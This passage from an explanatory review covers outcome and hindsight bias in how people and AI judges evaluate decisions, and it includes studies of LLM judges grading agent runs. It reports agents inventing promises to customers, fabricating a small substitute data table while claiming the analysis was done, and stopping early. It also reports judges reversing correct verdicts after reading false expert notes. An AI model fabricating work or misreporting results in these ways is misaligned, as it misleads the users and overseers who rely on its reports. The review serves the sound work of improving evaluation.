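Share of flags that are right = (0.05 × 0.613) / (0.05 × 0.613 + 0.95 × 0.33) ≈ 9%

The step judge flagged none of 100 correct runs, but it reliably caught only one of the four invented promises in the test. Reading the steps did not make it check the agent's reply. In one run, the agent told the customer that it had also cancelled a subscription, although the record mentioned no subscription. The judge went through all six steps, found them in order and approved the run with 92% confidence.

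Planted faults probably also make the step judge look better than it would on natural ones. In the 75 runs with a wrong refund, the reply still gives the authorised amount, because Mohammadi kept the original text. When Qwen2.5 14B acted as the agent in 60 further runs, it always told the customer the amount it had actually refunded. An automatic checker found that the agent stopped early in 13 of these runs, and it found no other faults. The reply-only judge flagged 11 of those 13 runs and the step judge flagged six. However, the reply-only judge also flagged 18 of the other 47 runs, compared with four for the step judge.

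The reply-only judge passed many careless runs, but this doesn't show outcome bias, because the judge couldn't see faults that left no trace in the reply. Any model given only the reply would have the same problem, however capable it was. To show outcome bias, a judge must see what the agent did and rate those actions differently because of how the run ended.

### How the question can bring the result back in

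A judge can also see the steps but miss faults in them because of its prompt. Mohammadi showed Qwen2.5 14B every step but told it to report a fault only if the reply gave it a reason to. It flagged all 100 refunds that the agent had made without the check or for the wrong amount, but only 32 of the 50 lookups of an invented product and six of the 50 runs in which the agent never read the policy. When told to check each step, it flagged every fault. The faults it had missed did not affect the refund, so the misses could be mistaken for outcome bias, but the judge had been told to concentrate on the reply.

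*Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared two questions about the same records of runs through simulated household tasks, such as heating a mug and putting it on a table. Much of the study concerns Jev, a decision model that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of writing text. Jev received the full record of each run, including how it ended, and scored every action from 0 to 1.

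| Question about each action | Actions that completed part of the task | Actions that changed nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Will the task succeed after this action? | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| Did this action help achieve the goal? | 0.66 | 0.30 |

If a judge has seen how a run ends, the question about success has the same answer at every step, so it gives useful and useless actions similar scores. A small model trained on results alone completed 72.8% of its tasks. Adding Jev's scores for whether each action had helped to the training data raised this to 82.9%, while adding its scores for success instead lowered it to 69.3%.

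Later steps can be fair evidence about earlier ones. Carrying a mug away from the table may look like a detour until the agent heats it and brings it back. All six models that Liu and colleagues tested gave such actions higher average scores when they saw the rest of the run, and Jev's average rose from 0.41 to 0.59. But this comparison included only runs that succeeded, so part of the rise could come from models favoring any action in a run that ends well. The researchers hid the official success-or-failure label, but the final steps often reveal the result. *When the Critic Falls Behind* (2026) uses a judge prompt with an instruction not to guess whether the run succeeded.

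### Right answers and known results

A judge may overlook faulty reasoning because the answer is right. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Justice or Prejudice?*, called this fallacy oversight, and Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, repeated their test on newer models. Each judge compared two correct answers to a maths or science question, then compared them again after the better answer's reasoning was replaced with faulty reasoning that led to the same conclusion. In one case, the new reasoning used unicorn horns and a dragon's scale to calculate the price of a pen. A sound judge should switch to the other answer.

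Five models from 2026 failed to switch in 2% (Claude Haiku 5.5) to 10% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) of cases, beyond what chance would explain. GPT-6.1 Sol failed in 7%, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is long out of date, failed in 35%. These were single answers with absurd errors, which are much easier to notice than a skipped check in a long run record. Both answers were also correct, so a failure to switch shows that the judge tolerated bad reasoning, but not that it did so because the result was good.

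Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Endpoint-Conditioned Process Value*, examined how learning the result of a run affects a judge's ratings. Their agents had to write a test for a known bug in a program. A good test fails while the bug is present and passes after the fix. The agents didn't have the fix, so the only visible result was whether the test ran and failed on the faulty program. Of 1,255 runs, 722 produced a test that did. When the researchers later ran those tests on the repaired program, only 208 (29%) passed. Most of the others had failed for reasons unrelated to the bug.

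Qwen3-32B, a model from 2025, rated the quality of the work in each run twice, once without the visible result and once with it. In pairs where only one run had a good test, it rated that run higher 72.8% of the time without the visible result and 83.1% of the time with it.

Most of the informed judge's apparent advantage in reading run records comes from being given the result. Every good test was among the 722 runs, so the judge could improve its score just by marking down all the others. A company that already knows each run's result and cost would gain almost the same from either judge's ratings. They improve its ability to pick out good tests by 5.0 percentage points if the judge isn't given the result and by 5.6 if it is.

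The steps were most useful when the visible result did not distinguish one run from another. Among 722 runs with the same visible result, 42% of those that the uninformed judge rated above the median had a good test, compared with 17% of those below it. Reading the steps this well seems to require a fairly capable model. Yan and colleagues could not distinguish any benefit from four judges with smaller models from chance.

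The result clearly affected the ratings of the work, but this isn't necessarily bias, because the judge always received the true result, and a test that won't run is some evidence of poor work. An experimenter has to report a false result to find out how far a result can shift a judge's ratings away from the evidence.

### A false verdict from an expert

Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, did something close to this. Their judges had the full run record and tools for inspecting the finished work, so they could query a database the agent had changed or run the code it had written. The judges were Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7 and two open models from 2025, Qwen3-235B and GPT-OSS-120B. Each judge first decided three times whether the agent had completed its task, and the researchers took the majority verdict. They then repeated the process with an added note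 saying that a domain expert had already reviewed the run and was confident of the opposite verdict, so the note was false whenever the judge had been right.

The note overturned up to 40% of a judge's correct verdicts, depending on the model and the type of task. Across all five sets of tasks, it overturned 18% of Sonnet 4.6's correct verdicts. Even a hedged remark from someone who admitted they had only skimmed the run overturned about 10%.

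Gathering evidence often failed to correct the error. In one run, the agent had to copy 200 customer records into a database. Without the note, the judge found all 200 new records and passed the run with 99% confidence. With the note, it found the same 200 records but failed the run, writing that it deferred to the expert. Brown and colleagues had a panel of three models, including Opus 4.7 itself, compare the judges' investigations with and without the note. The panel attributed 67% of Sonnet 4.6's wrongly overturned verdicts and 75% of Opus 4.7's to this kind of deference, in which the judge reaches the right conclusion and then overrides it. The judge in the database case admitted what had swayed it, whereas the forecasting models that used forbidden knowledge mostly showed no trace of it in their reasoning.

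In other cases the note changed how the judge investigated. One agent was asked to analyse a database of about 300,000 employees, but it made up a table of 12 employees and analysed that instead. Without a note, the judge made 30 tool calls, found the real tables and rated the work 25% complete. When a note said the work was finished, the judge stopped after 11 calls, rated the work 95% complete and dismissed the invented data as a minor concern.

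In four of the five sets of tasks, the judges reversed more correct verdicts when falsely told that good work had failed than when falsely told that bad work had succeeded. The exception was a set of software repairs, where Brown and colleagues suggest that the agents' own passing tests made success easier to believe.

Some deference to an expert is reasonable. When Sonnet 4.6 had been wrong, the expert's note was true, and the model corrected 30% of those verdicts, though only about a third of the corrections came from better investigation. But an expert's opinion shouldn't outweigh a count the judge has just made itself. Adding a warning that earlier reviews might be unreliable cut Sonnet 4.6's harmful reversals from 18% to 5%, but also cut its helpful ones from 30% to 12%.

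This is confirmation bias, a tendency to interpret evidence as supporting an expected answer. It differs from outcome bias because these judges had to say whether the agent had succeeded, not how good its decisions were, and a report of failure is relevant to whether it succeeded even if the report is false. Nobody seems to have published the corresponding test of outcome bias, which would keep the run record fixed, change only the reported result and ask how good the agent's decisions were.

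Such a test would be the bypass case with an agent in place of the physician. Chance would have to settle the result after the agent's last decision, so that both endings are believable. For example, an order might succeed or fail depending on whether the supplier's server is working when it arrives. A version with no ending would provide a baseline. Until such a test is run, it is unknown how large outcome bias is in judges of AI agents, or whether bad luck lowers their grades more than good luck raises them.

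### Which agent and which step caused the failure

When several agents work together and fail, developers want to know which of them went wrong and where. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) gives an example in which a program correctly found that Braintree and Honolulu were the US presidents' birthplaces farthest apart. The next agent misread this as Honolulu and Quincy, and the others carried the mistake into the final answer.

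In tests of this skill, known as failure attribution, a judge must name the agent and the step responsible. The judge usually has to find the earliest error that made the run fail, according to *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026). Naming the agent is easier than naming the step, because one agent may act many times. The best-known test, Who&When, has 184 failed runs labelled by expert consensus, according to *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026). Its successor, Who&When Pro, uses planted errors.

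Guo and colleagues compared eight methods on both tests, using Jev as the judge throughout. In the simplest method, Jev reads the whole record and picks the decisive step. BLADE, their own method, first identifies which earlier messages each step relied on and checks whether the agent used them faithfully.

| Failed runs | Type of error | Right step, simplest method | Right step, BLADE | Right agent, BLADE |
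|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, hand-crafted system | Natural | 24.1% | 31.0% | 58.6% |
| Who&When, generated systems | Natural | 50.0% | 54.0% | 66.7% |
| Who&When Pro, Magentic-One | Planted | 78.7% | 80.9% | 84.0% |
| Who&When Pro, DyLAN | Planted | 52.6% | 56.6% | 59.2% |
| Who&When Pro, MetaGPT | Planted | 54.3% | 65.4% | 65.4% |

BLADE found the right step at least as often as any other method on all five sets. The figures date from October 2026, but they cover only one cheap decision model, and the leading language models may do better. The hand-crafted system in the first row is also Magentic-One, so BLADE located 81% of the planted errors in that system but only 31% of the natural ones. The runs may differ in other ways, such as length. Still, the gap is a reason not to trust a judge just because it finds planted errors, and so is the step judge's poor record on real early stops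 at the support desk.

Some answers marked wrong may be defensible. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) presents a test that keeps the views of several annotators, on the grounds that people with different ideas of how the agents should have done the task can reasonably disagree about which steps caused a failure. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), another test, also reports how often a judge comes within a set number of steps of the official answer.

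A judge that scores well on these tests could still be unfair to the agents. Who&When counts an error as decisive if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success, which people can work out only after the fact. For example, an agent might copy a wrong figure from a reputable website. Correcting the figure would have saved the run, but whether the agent was careless depends on whether it had any reason to doubt the figure at the time. Who&When, Who&When Pro and *Seeing the Whole Elephant* also contain only failed runs, and the judge's task is to say which agent was at fault. A judge gets no credit for finding that every agent acted sensibly, so its score doesn't measure how often it would find fault with a sound run that ended badly.

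## Audits that use recorded outcomes

Auditors check whether people, or software acting for them, followed the rules and took reasonable care. *Beyond Individual Fault*, a proposed framework for judging medical liability in obstetrics, separates what was wrong with a patient from what staff could reasonably have detected at the time. An auditor has to judge what staff could have detected, but the file usually also records how the case ended.

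### Doctors and insolvency professionals

Knowing the outcome also affects the judgment of trained professionals. Plaum, Visser and colleagues (2024), in *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias*, gave 191 Dutch doctors, most of them emergency physicians, four descriptions of patients and their treatment, which ranged from excellent to poor. Each description had a good outcome, a bad outcome or none, chosen at random. The doctors said whether the care was adequate and estimated how likely a bad outcome had been. The table shows three of the cases.

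| Case and intended quality of care | Ending | Doctors who rated the care adequate | Estimated likelihood of a bad ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal pain, good care | Good | 88% | 20.0% |
| | None | 84% | 14.9% |
| | Bad | 44% | 32.4% |
| Trauma, below-average care | Good | 43% | 31.5% |
| | None | 31% | 32.1% |
| | Bad | 9% | 43.5% |
| Chest pain, poor care | Good | 24% | 38.2% |
| | None | 8% | 49.2% |
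| | Bad | 5% | 62.2% |

The doctors who weren't told the outcome provide a baseline, which the large replication of the bypass experiment lacked. A bad outcome halved approval of good care and a good outcome tripled approval of poor care, and the doctors' years of experience made no difference. The tripling is less certain because the groups were small.

In the fourth case, a headache with excellent care, the ending had no detectable effect on either answer. All three groups put the chance of a bad ending at 7% or 8%. Plaum and colleagues suggest that the doctors recognised the bad ending as rare even after reading that it had happened. The other descriptions, like the flood story, gave no odds, so some of the rise in estimated likelihood may be reasonable. The missing odds do less to justify the differences in adequacy ratings, since all three groups read the same account of what the doctor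 did.

*Hindsight bias and outcome bias in judging directors' liability* (Strohmaier, Pluut and colleagues, 2020) reports two experiments with lawyers, trustees and other insolvency professionals, more than 80% of whom investigated or decided liability cases. The participants read about a new chief executive with a risky plan to rescue a struggling company. Some learned that the company went bankrupt, and others did not learn the outcome. The second experiment added a group who learned that the plan had worked.

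| Experiment | Rating | No ending | Bankruptcy | Rescue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (633 people) | Plan, from 1 (very good) to 11 (very bad) | 4.83 | 6.19 | – |
| | Likelihood of bankruptcy | 48.5% | 52.1% | – |
| | Legal responsibility, from 1 to 7 | 2.39 | 2.82 | – |
| 2 (836 people) | Plan, from 1 (very good) to 7 (very bad) | 3.63 | 4.46 | 2.53 |
| | Likelihood of bankruptcy | 34.0% | 41.9% | – |
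| | Legal responsibility, from 1 to 7 | 3.28 | 3.32 | – |

In both experiments, participants rated the plan about two thirds of a standard deviation worse when they were told of the bankruptcy. In the first, their estimates of the likelihood of bankruptcy rose by less than four percentage points, so reviewers can think much less of a decision while barely changing their estimate of the odds. However, the researchers had told participants to ignore the bankruptcy when estimating its likelihood, which may have limited the increase.

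The effect on legal responsibility did not recur in the second experiment. Everyone in that experiment read a description of the bankruptcy before judging legal responsibility, and the group that had been given no ending had to imagine that the bankruptcy had happened. Imagining it may have been enough to make them judge more harshly. Strohmaier and colleagues had also dropped a question about negligence. The experiments are therefore good evidence that a failure makes a director's plan look worse, but not that it makes a finding of liability more likely.

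### Traces of the result throughout a file

In a real file, unlike in these experiments, the result may also have influenced how people described the events before it. *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?* (Zhu, Li and Mao, 2026) measured this in American hospital records by asking four small open models to choose each patient's diagnosis from 50 groups. The models were right 25.4% of the time when they read information from the patient's arrival and earlier medical history, and 45.3% of the time when they read the history in the discharge summary, which doctors write when the patient leaves. Deleting the names of diagnoses lowered both scores but left the gap at about 20 points.

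Other words still pointed to the diagnosis, such as "melena" (black stools), which suggests bleeding in the gut. The patient may have mentioned black stools on arrival, or a doctor who knew the diagnosis may have picked out that detail later. The records don't include the emergency doctor's original notes, so Zhu and colleagues treat the gap as an upper limit on the effect of hindsight. An auditor who reads such a history could easily find a missed diagnosis more obvious than it was.

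### Wrong decisions in the records of past cases

Files used in audits and approvals may also include decisions about other people. In *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions*, Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether these decisions sway models that are supposed to apply written rules. The models decided 65 refund, warranty and similar requests under paraphrased policies from companies such as Airbnb and Apple, and from the US tax authority. All were close calls for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the study's main model. With each request, the models saw three past cases nearly identical to it, but with facts that called more clearly for approval or for denial. The researchers varied these facts and the recorded decisions separately.

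In one request, an Airbnb guest asked for a refund because the hot water ran out after ten minutes. DeepSeek approved it three times out of six when given no past cases. It never approved the request when given three weak claims marked "deny", but approved it every time when the researchers changed only those marks to "approve".

The table shows how each kind of change affected approval rates, in percentage points.

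| Model | Recorded decisions changed from "deny" to "approve" | Weak past claims replaced by strong ones, with no decisions shown |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | +39.1 | −23.8 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +28.2 | −22.1 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +23.3 | −19.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +11.0 | −27.2 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | +3.8 (not significant) | −12.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −3.1 (not significant) | −27.2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | −4.4 (not significant) | −19.0 |

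Yao and colleagues also ran a more realistic test, in which a keyword search chose the past cases from a store. Reversing every decision in the store, so that all of them were wrong, moved DeepSeek's approval rate 24.9 points towards the wrong decisions. The shift was still 15.6 points when the store held no near-copies of the request. Opus 5.5 and Sol showed no detectable shift.

Instructions reduced the effect of the recorded decisions but did not eliminate it. For DeepSeek, the effect fell from 39.0 points to 21.8 with a warning that past decisions might be wrong and that the written criteria decide, and to 29.1 with an instruction not to rely on those decisions at all.

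The right-hand column of the table shows that past cases influence even the models that disregard the recorded decisions. For example, a guest's complaint about having only ten minutes of hot water seems minor next to cases where guests had no running water. The search also returned cases with correct decisions, and seeing these reduced agreement with human reviewers by 19.7 points for Opus 5.5 and 15.4 points for Sol, compared with seeing no past cases.

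Following past decisions can be reasonable. When a policy excludes "minor inconveniences" without defining them, earlier rulings can show how the company interprets the phrase. The written policy did not directly settle 35 of the 40 requests that human reviewers examined. But DeepSeek's answers matched the reviewers' answers 18.6 percentage points less often when it was given past decisions that contradicted the reviewers than when it was given none, so it gave wrong decisions too much weight.

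### Following a precedent and judging by results

The recorded outcomes in this experiment are rulings on other customers' requests, not consequences of the decision under review. A past ruling may help a reviewer interpret a rule, whereas a patient's death does not change what the rule required of the doctor.

DeepSeek's results show that an entry in a file can influence a model more than written rules do, and that telling the model to disregard the entry may not prevent this. A recorded death or bankruptcy might also sway DeepSeek, but these results can't be used to estimate by how much. Opus 5.5 resisted the influence of past rulings, but it could still treat a patient's death as a sign that the doctor was careless.

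*Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) comes closer to testing outcome bias, because it examines how models respond when a good decision fails by chance. An agent had to choose between two tools for a routine task. In a log of 180 to 365 past runs of each tool, one had succeeded 80–93% of the time and the other 50–70%. The agent chose the better tool, but the tool failed. A model then wrote a lesson from this run, and a fresh session of the same model received the log, the last result and the lesson before choosing a tool for the next run.

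Across 11 current models, 11.6% of these choices were for the worse tool. This fell to 0.4% when an irrelevant note replaced the lesson, even though the models still had information about the failure. The lesson had a clear effect on six models, including Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7, but little or no effect on the five Claude and GPT models. The effect was more than four times as large when the log did not include a statement that failures were independent of each other. Without that statement, it could be reasonable to infer from a recent failure that the tool had developed a fault.

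The models were choosing their next action rather than grading the last one, so this is still not a direct test of outcome bias. But it suggests a risk for audits, which often end in written lessons. A lesson drawn from one unlucky case may mislead later readers even when they have the full statistics.

### Right results from broken procedures

Auditors could rely on results with little harm if good results nearly always came from sound procedures. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CXBENCH*, tested whether they do in customer service for banking, insurance, healthcare and three other regulated fields. Seven models each handled 120 requests from simulated customers. The researchers scored the result and the procedure separately, using fixed rules and a model judge to check the procedure.

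For example, if a customer reports a wrong bank transfer by phone and the bank wants written confirmation, American rules require the bank to tell the customer so and give an address. An agent that files the dispute correctly but never mentions this gets the right result without following the required procedure.

| Result and procedure | Runs | Share of all 840 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Right result, sound procedure | 116 | 13.8% |
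| Right result, broken procedure | 466 | 55.5% |
| Wrong result | 258 | 30.7% |

If an auditor approved every run with a correct result, 80% of the approved runs would have an unsound procedure. In banking, 94% of runs had a correct result, but only 6% also had a sound procedure.

The result was still evidence of whether the procedure was sound, especially when the result was wrong. The published rates for GPT-5.4 imply that its procedure was sound in 25 of the 77 runs with a right result (32%) and in one of the 43 with a wrong result (2%). Part of this difference may arise because an agent that gives up early also misses required steps.

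The 80% figure depends on a strict standard, under which one missed requirement fails the whole run. Some requirements are company practice rather than law. One such insurance rule, which sets the order of two checks, was marked as broken in 47 of the 466 runs. Failures that the judge marked by mistake probably explain little of the gap. In 120 runs that an expert reviewed, 95% of the procedure failures the judge marked were correct, though the researchers had used the same runs to develop the judge. None of the seven models is among today's leading models, and newer ones may follow procedures better.

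Auditors can also be too strict about procedure. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five models review answers to 19 compliance tasks, and varied how much detail the records gave about the steps behind each answer. The reviewers caught nearly all the errors at every level of detail, but some rejected sound answers more often when the records were more detailed.

### What outcomes show across many cases

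These problems might seem to justify leaving outcomes out of audit files altogether, but then nobody could use the files to find out which practices cause harm. One bad result says little about a decision, while hundreds of results can show that something is wrong. The earlier calculation for careful and careless surgeons extends to a surgeon with *n* patients, *h* of them harmed:

Odds of carelessness = (0.20 / 0.80) × (0.15 / 0.05)^*h* × (0.85 / 0.95)^(*n* − *h*)

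If 15 of 100 patients were harmed, the probability that the surgeon was careless would be above 99%. If five were harmed, it would be about 0.2%, even though each of those five files, read alone, would raise the probability of carelessness.

This calculation assumes that all surgeons treat similar patients. A surgeon who accepts the sickest patients could have a poor record despite excellent care, so an auditor has to compare surgeons on similar cases. The auditor also needs the files of patients who did well. Plaum and colleagues point out that a hospital that investigates only bad outcomes will miss poor care that happened to end well. It also can't tell whether a practice that appears in many of its bad cases is just as common in the good ones.

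Outcomes can also show that a rule needs changing. If staff follow a procedure perfectly and patients are still harmed, an audit of compliance alone would find nothing wrong. CXBench is similarly limited because its scores don't measure whether a missing notice would harm a customer. A bank could find out by comparing how often customers lose their disputes with and without the notice.

Unequal treatment may likewise be visible only across many cases. *Beyond Task Completion (2026)* warns that AI agents may demand extra identity checks from some groups of customers, though in any one record the extra check might look like ordinary caution. *Can LLMs Synthesize Court-Ready Statistical Evidence? (2026)* examines AI-assisted statistics on sentencing for claims under California's Racial Justice Act. A single long prison sentence may have a plausible justification, so a court needs records of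 many defendants' sentences to see a difference between racial groups.

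## Hiding the result and other remedies

Auditors need results to compare many cases, but an auditor judging whether one decision was sound may do better without knowing how it turned out. Blinding means withholding information, here the result, from the person or model that judges. Easier remedies still show the judge the result. They change only the prompt, by adding an instruction, such as a warning about bias, or by asking the question in a different form.

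### Warnings in the prompt

Sumita, Takeuchi and Kashima (2024), in *Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models*, borrowed two instructions from research on online workers. One named a bias and told the model to be aware of it while answering. The other told the model to answer as it believed most people would. They tested both instructions on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which OpenAI has long since replaced. The six biases they tested did not include hindsight or outcome bias.

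In one test, models had to choose the better of two texts after reading that most people preferred one of them. The researchers asked about each pair twice, naming a different text as the favourite each time. GPT-3.5 sided with the supposed majority both times for 52.4% of the pairs, and GPT-4 for 21.4%. A warning about this bias reduced the figures to 26.0% and 14.2%. A warning about the order of the texts made almost no difference, and order still decided about 24% of GPT-3.5's choices and 15% of GPT-4's. Telling GPT-3.5 to answer like most people made the bias worse, and it then followed the supposed majority for 95.5% of the pairs.

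Sumita and colleagues point out that a warning of this kind works only if its writer knows which bias to name. Someone reviewing a past decision does know, but the model still has to judge how far to correct. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded AI agents, a warning about unreliable earlier reviews made it resist true reports as well as false ones. A warning about outcome bias could similarly lead a model to dismiss a result that is real evidence of carelessness.

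### Asking for several estimates

One way to change the form of the question is to show a model both endings of a story. This made GPT-4's risk ratings consistent but not its judgments of blame, and a real case has only one ending to show. Another way is to ask for several estimates and average them, which can improve accuracy in people because some of their errors cancel out.

Jhang asked models for five probabilities in a single answer, each with a weight for how likely the model thought that estimate was to be right. In one question, a man named Tomasz goes hiking every weekend and keeps a list of the birds he sees. GPT-6.1 Sol put the probability that he drove a long-haul truck and belonged to a birdwatching club at 2%. Its five estimates in a separate conversation ranged from 0.5% to 5% and had a weighted average of 1.925%. Estimates written in one answer are not independent, and averaging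 can't remove an error that all five share.

The effect of five estimates on hindsight bias varied between models. When Gemini 3.8 Flash, at its high reasoning setting, was told a result and instructed to set it aside, its probabilities averaged 3.99 points lower than its estimates without the result. With five estimates, they were 0.54 points higher. Claude Sonnet 5.5 had also overcorrected, and five estimates raised its answers by 1.75 points, towards those it gave without knowing the result.

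Jhang also told models that something had happened and then asked how likely it was, so the right answer was 100%. Asking for five estimates reduced Sonnet 5.5's average error by 4.19 points but increased gpt-oss-120b's by 10.68 points. Of the 45 tests Jhang fixed in advance, covering four kinds of bias, 11 confirmed a difference. Only the increase in gpt-oss-120b's error was clearly above the minimum size Jhang had set for a difference to matter.

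A later experiment tested four other models on questions with exact answers. Some questions required the models to update a probability using new evidence. Others gave the same figures as either success rates or failure rates, which shouldn't affect the answer. The table shows the average errors in percentage points.

| What the prompt asked for | Error in updating a probability | Error on success and failure questions | Difference between the success and failure versions |
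|---|---|---|---|
| One estimate | 5.05 | 7.89 | 9.22 |
| One estimate after a step-by-step calculation | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Several estimates | 7.75 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Several estimates with weights | 10.51 | 2.13 | 4.04 |

Asking for weights increased the three errors by 2.75, 2.05 and 3.88 points (the table's figures are rounded). Taking a plain average of the same answers changed the errors by less than 0.07 points, so the arithmetic of weighting did not cause the increase. Asking for several estimates helped with the success and failure questions, but when weights were included, most of that improvement came from one model, Google's Gemma 4 26B. A calculation worked best throughout. When a file states the odds, a reviewer should therefore ask the model to do the calculation. When it doesn't, the reviewer would have to test whether asking for several estimates helps with their own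 model.

### A model as adviser to people

People who review decisions can also consult a model about their own judgment. *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) describes a trial by the Behavioural Insights Team, a British research organisation, with 3,793 adults in Britain and the United States. One of its five tasks tested outcome bias. Participants imagined driving a taxi to the airport with a passenger who had to be on time. A very accurate app showed that 15% of drivers were late on the express route and 11% on the industrial route. In the scenario, participants took the industrial route, and the passenger either caught the flight or missed it. They then chose a route for the next trip.

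The missed flight should hardly affect that choice. If the 11% figure came from 1,000 trips, one more late arrival would raise it to 11.1%. But among people without a model, the share choosing the express route was 32 percentage points higher after a missed flight than after a smooth trip. Among those who had to consult Gemini 2.5 Flash before answering, the gap was 10 points. The gap did not differ significantly from the no-model result when people could choose whether to open the chat, or when they had to use it but the model asked them questions instead of giving answers.

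The model had information on whether the passenger had caught the flight, so hiding the result can't explain the smaller gap. The gap probably shrank because the model pointed people to the two percentages. Most real reviews have no such figures, so this help would be unavailable. People in the task also said what they would do next, not how good the first decision had been.

The size of the benefit is uncertain because many people dropped out. In the group without a model, 94% finished the survey, compared with 70% of those who had to consult the model and 65% of those who received questions from it. BIT calculated that, in the worst case, the differences between groups could shrink substantially or reverse. In another task, the advice also made people more susceptible to a sales trick that used an overpriced magazine subscription as a decoy to make a second one look attractive. In BIT's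 own trials of the chat, the model could identify the decoy and then recommend the subscription it was meant to promote.

### A judgment from a copy that hasn't seen the fact

A model can be run again in a new conversation that never mentions the result, whereas a person can't unlearn it. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, gave two models a tool for doing this themselves. They tested for racial bias, gender bias and sycophancy (here, siding with the user). They did not test for hindsight bias, which they mention only as an example of how poorly people imagine not knowing something.

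In one of their cases, GPT-4.1 had to say whether it would publish a photographer's picture if it did not know the photographer's race and gender. It used the tool as follows:

1. It rewrote the case without the race and gender.
2. It sent the new version, with the question, to a copy of itself.
3. The copy, which could see nothing else from the conversation, answered.
4. GPT-4.1 read that answer and gave the user its own decision, which could have been different.

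Telling the model to ignore the photographer's race leaves the race in the conversation, so the model has to guess how it would have answered without knowing it. If a copy of the model sees only a rewritten case with no trace of the race, the race can't affect the copy's answer.

From an earlier dataset, Christian and Mazor adapted 65 yes-or-no questions about people, such as whether to approve a loan or a promotion. They made eight versions of each by varying race and gender, and a ninth that mentioned neither. They measured each answer by the model's odds of saying yes:

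Response = ln(P(yes) / P(no))

The table shows how far the responses were, on average, from the responses to the version that didn't mention race or gender. The two models are GPT-4.1, from 2025, and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B, from 2024. Neither is now close to the leading models.

| What the model was told | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about bias | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Do not discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
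| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Answer as if you didn't know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Judge only a rewritten case, in the same conversation | 3.81 | 7.25 |

A difference of 3.85 multiplies the odds by about 47. That would raise a 50% chance of a yes to 98% but barely change a 99.9% chance, so the figures don't show how many decisions changed.

All the instructions moved the answers further from those the models gave when they really didn't know. The first three partly reduced the differences between groups, and in the last condition the differences were no longer significant. Both can happen because a model that says yes to everybody treats all groups equally without answering as it would have if it had known less. The same could happen with a known result. A model told to ignore a patient's death might approve of every physician's decision, however the case ended. Its ratings would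 show no outcome bias, but they would be useless as before-the-fact judgments.

The last row of the table matters most for anyone designing a review. The models received a clean version of the case and an instruction to consider only that version, but the original was still earlier in the conversation. A reviewer who pastes in the whole file and then asks for a judgment on the first half creates much the same situation.

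When Christian and Mazor supplied the answer of a properly blinded copy, both models mostly adopted it. Their responses came closer to the blinded ones than they were with no instruction, and no longer significantly favoured any group. When the models were told to ignore race and gender but not prompted to use the tool, GPT-4.1 used it in 24% of cases and Qwen in 30%. GPT-4.1 never stated the person's race or gender in these calls, but it left in a "he" or "she" in a third of them. Some calls also left out the question, even though the copy could not see the earlier conversation. A company that wants a blinded judgment should therefore build the step into its process and check the text the copy receives.

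### When the model overrules its copy

The models did not always accept the copy's answer. For the test of sycophancy, Christian and Mazor wrote 60 disputes, such as one between roommates over cleaning. The model read both sides' accounts, one labelled as the user's, and chose who was right. For the blinded copy, random letters replaced the labels, as in "Person D" and "Person Q". GPT-4.1 accepted the copy's verdict 83% of the time when it favoured the user and 76% when it didn't. With the copy's help, both models still favoured the user, though much less than with instructions alone. A plain instruction not to be sycophantic made GPT-4.1 favour the other side.

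Christian and Mazor conclude that the models were sometimes knowingly biased. The figures show that the user's identity affected whether GPT-4.1 accepted the verdict, but they can't show what the model "knew". The practical advantage of using a copy is that any reviewer can see what the copy received, what it answered and where the final answer differs. Written reasoning doesn't reliably reveal that much.

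A similar split could occur after a bad result. The copy might call a decision sound, and the model that was told about the death might overrule it. Christian and Mazor didn't test this, so we don't know how often it would happen, but the possibility is a good reason to keep both judgments and not just the final one.

### A two-stage review of one incident

Suppose an engineer at an online shop learns of a security flaw in the payments database. They install the update that fixes it at 14:00 on a Tuesday instead of waiting until night, when there are few customers. Payments fail at 14:20 and stay down for three hours.

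In the first stage, someone who won't judge the decision prepares a file of records that existed at 14:00. It contains the security notice, the company's rules, the result of a test installation and the history of 50 similar updates, one of which caused an outage. It leaves out the incident ticket and everything people wrote afterwards. A model in a new conversation, or a person who hasn't heard about the outage, reads the file and answers four questions. What could the engineer have done? What did the records show about the risks? Was the choice reasonable? What information is missing?

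The file puts the chance of an attack before nightfall at 1% and its cost at $2 million. A daytime outage would cost $200,000, and one at night almost nothing. The reviewer can therefore compare the expected costs:

Updating at once = 0.02 × $200,000 = $4,000

Waiting until night = 0.01 × $2,000,000 = $20,000

The reviewer records that the decision was sound and that the chance of an outage was about 2%. The company saves this judgment with the reasons for it and a timestamp, so that nobody can alter it later.

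In the second stage, the reviewer learns about the outage and what investigators found. The reviewer may change the rating but has to name the record that justifies the change.

| What the reviewer learns | Rating of the engineer's decision | What the company should do next |
|---|---|---|
| Payments were down for three hours | No change | Count two outages in 51 updates |
| The update conflicted with an old program that was on no list | No change | List the program |
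| The engineer's screen had shown a warning about the conflict at 13:52 | Probably lower | Include such warnings in future files |

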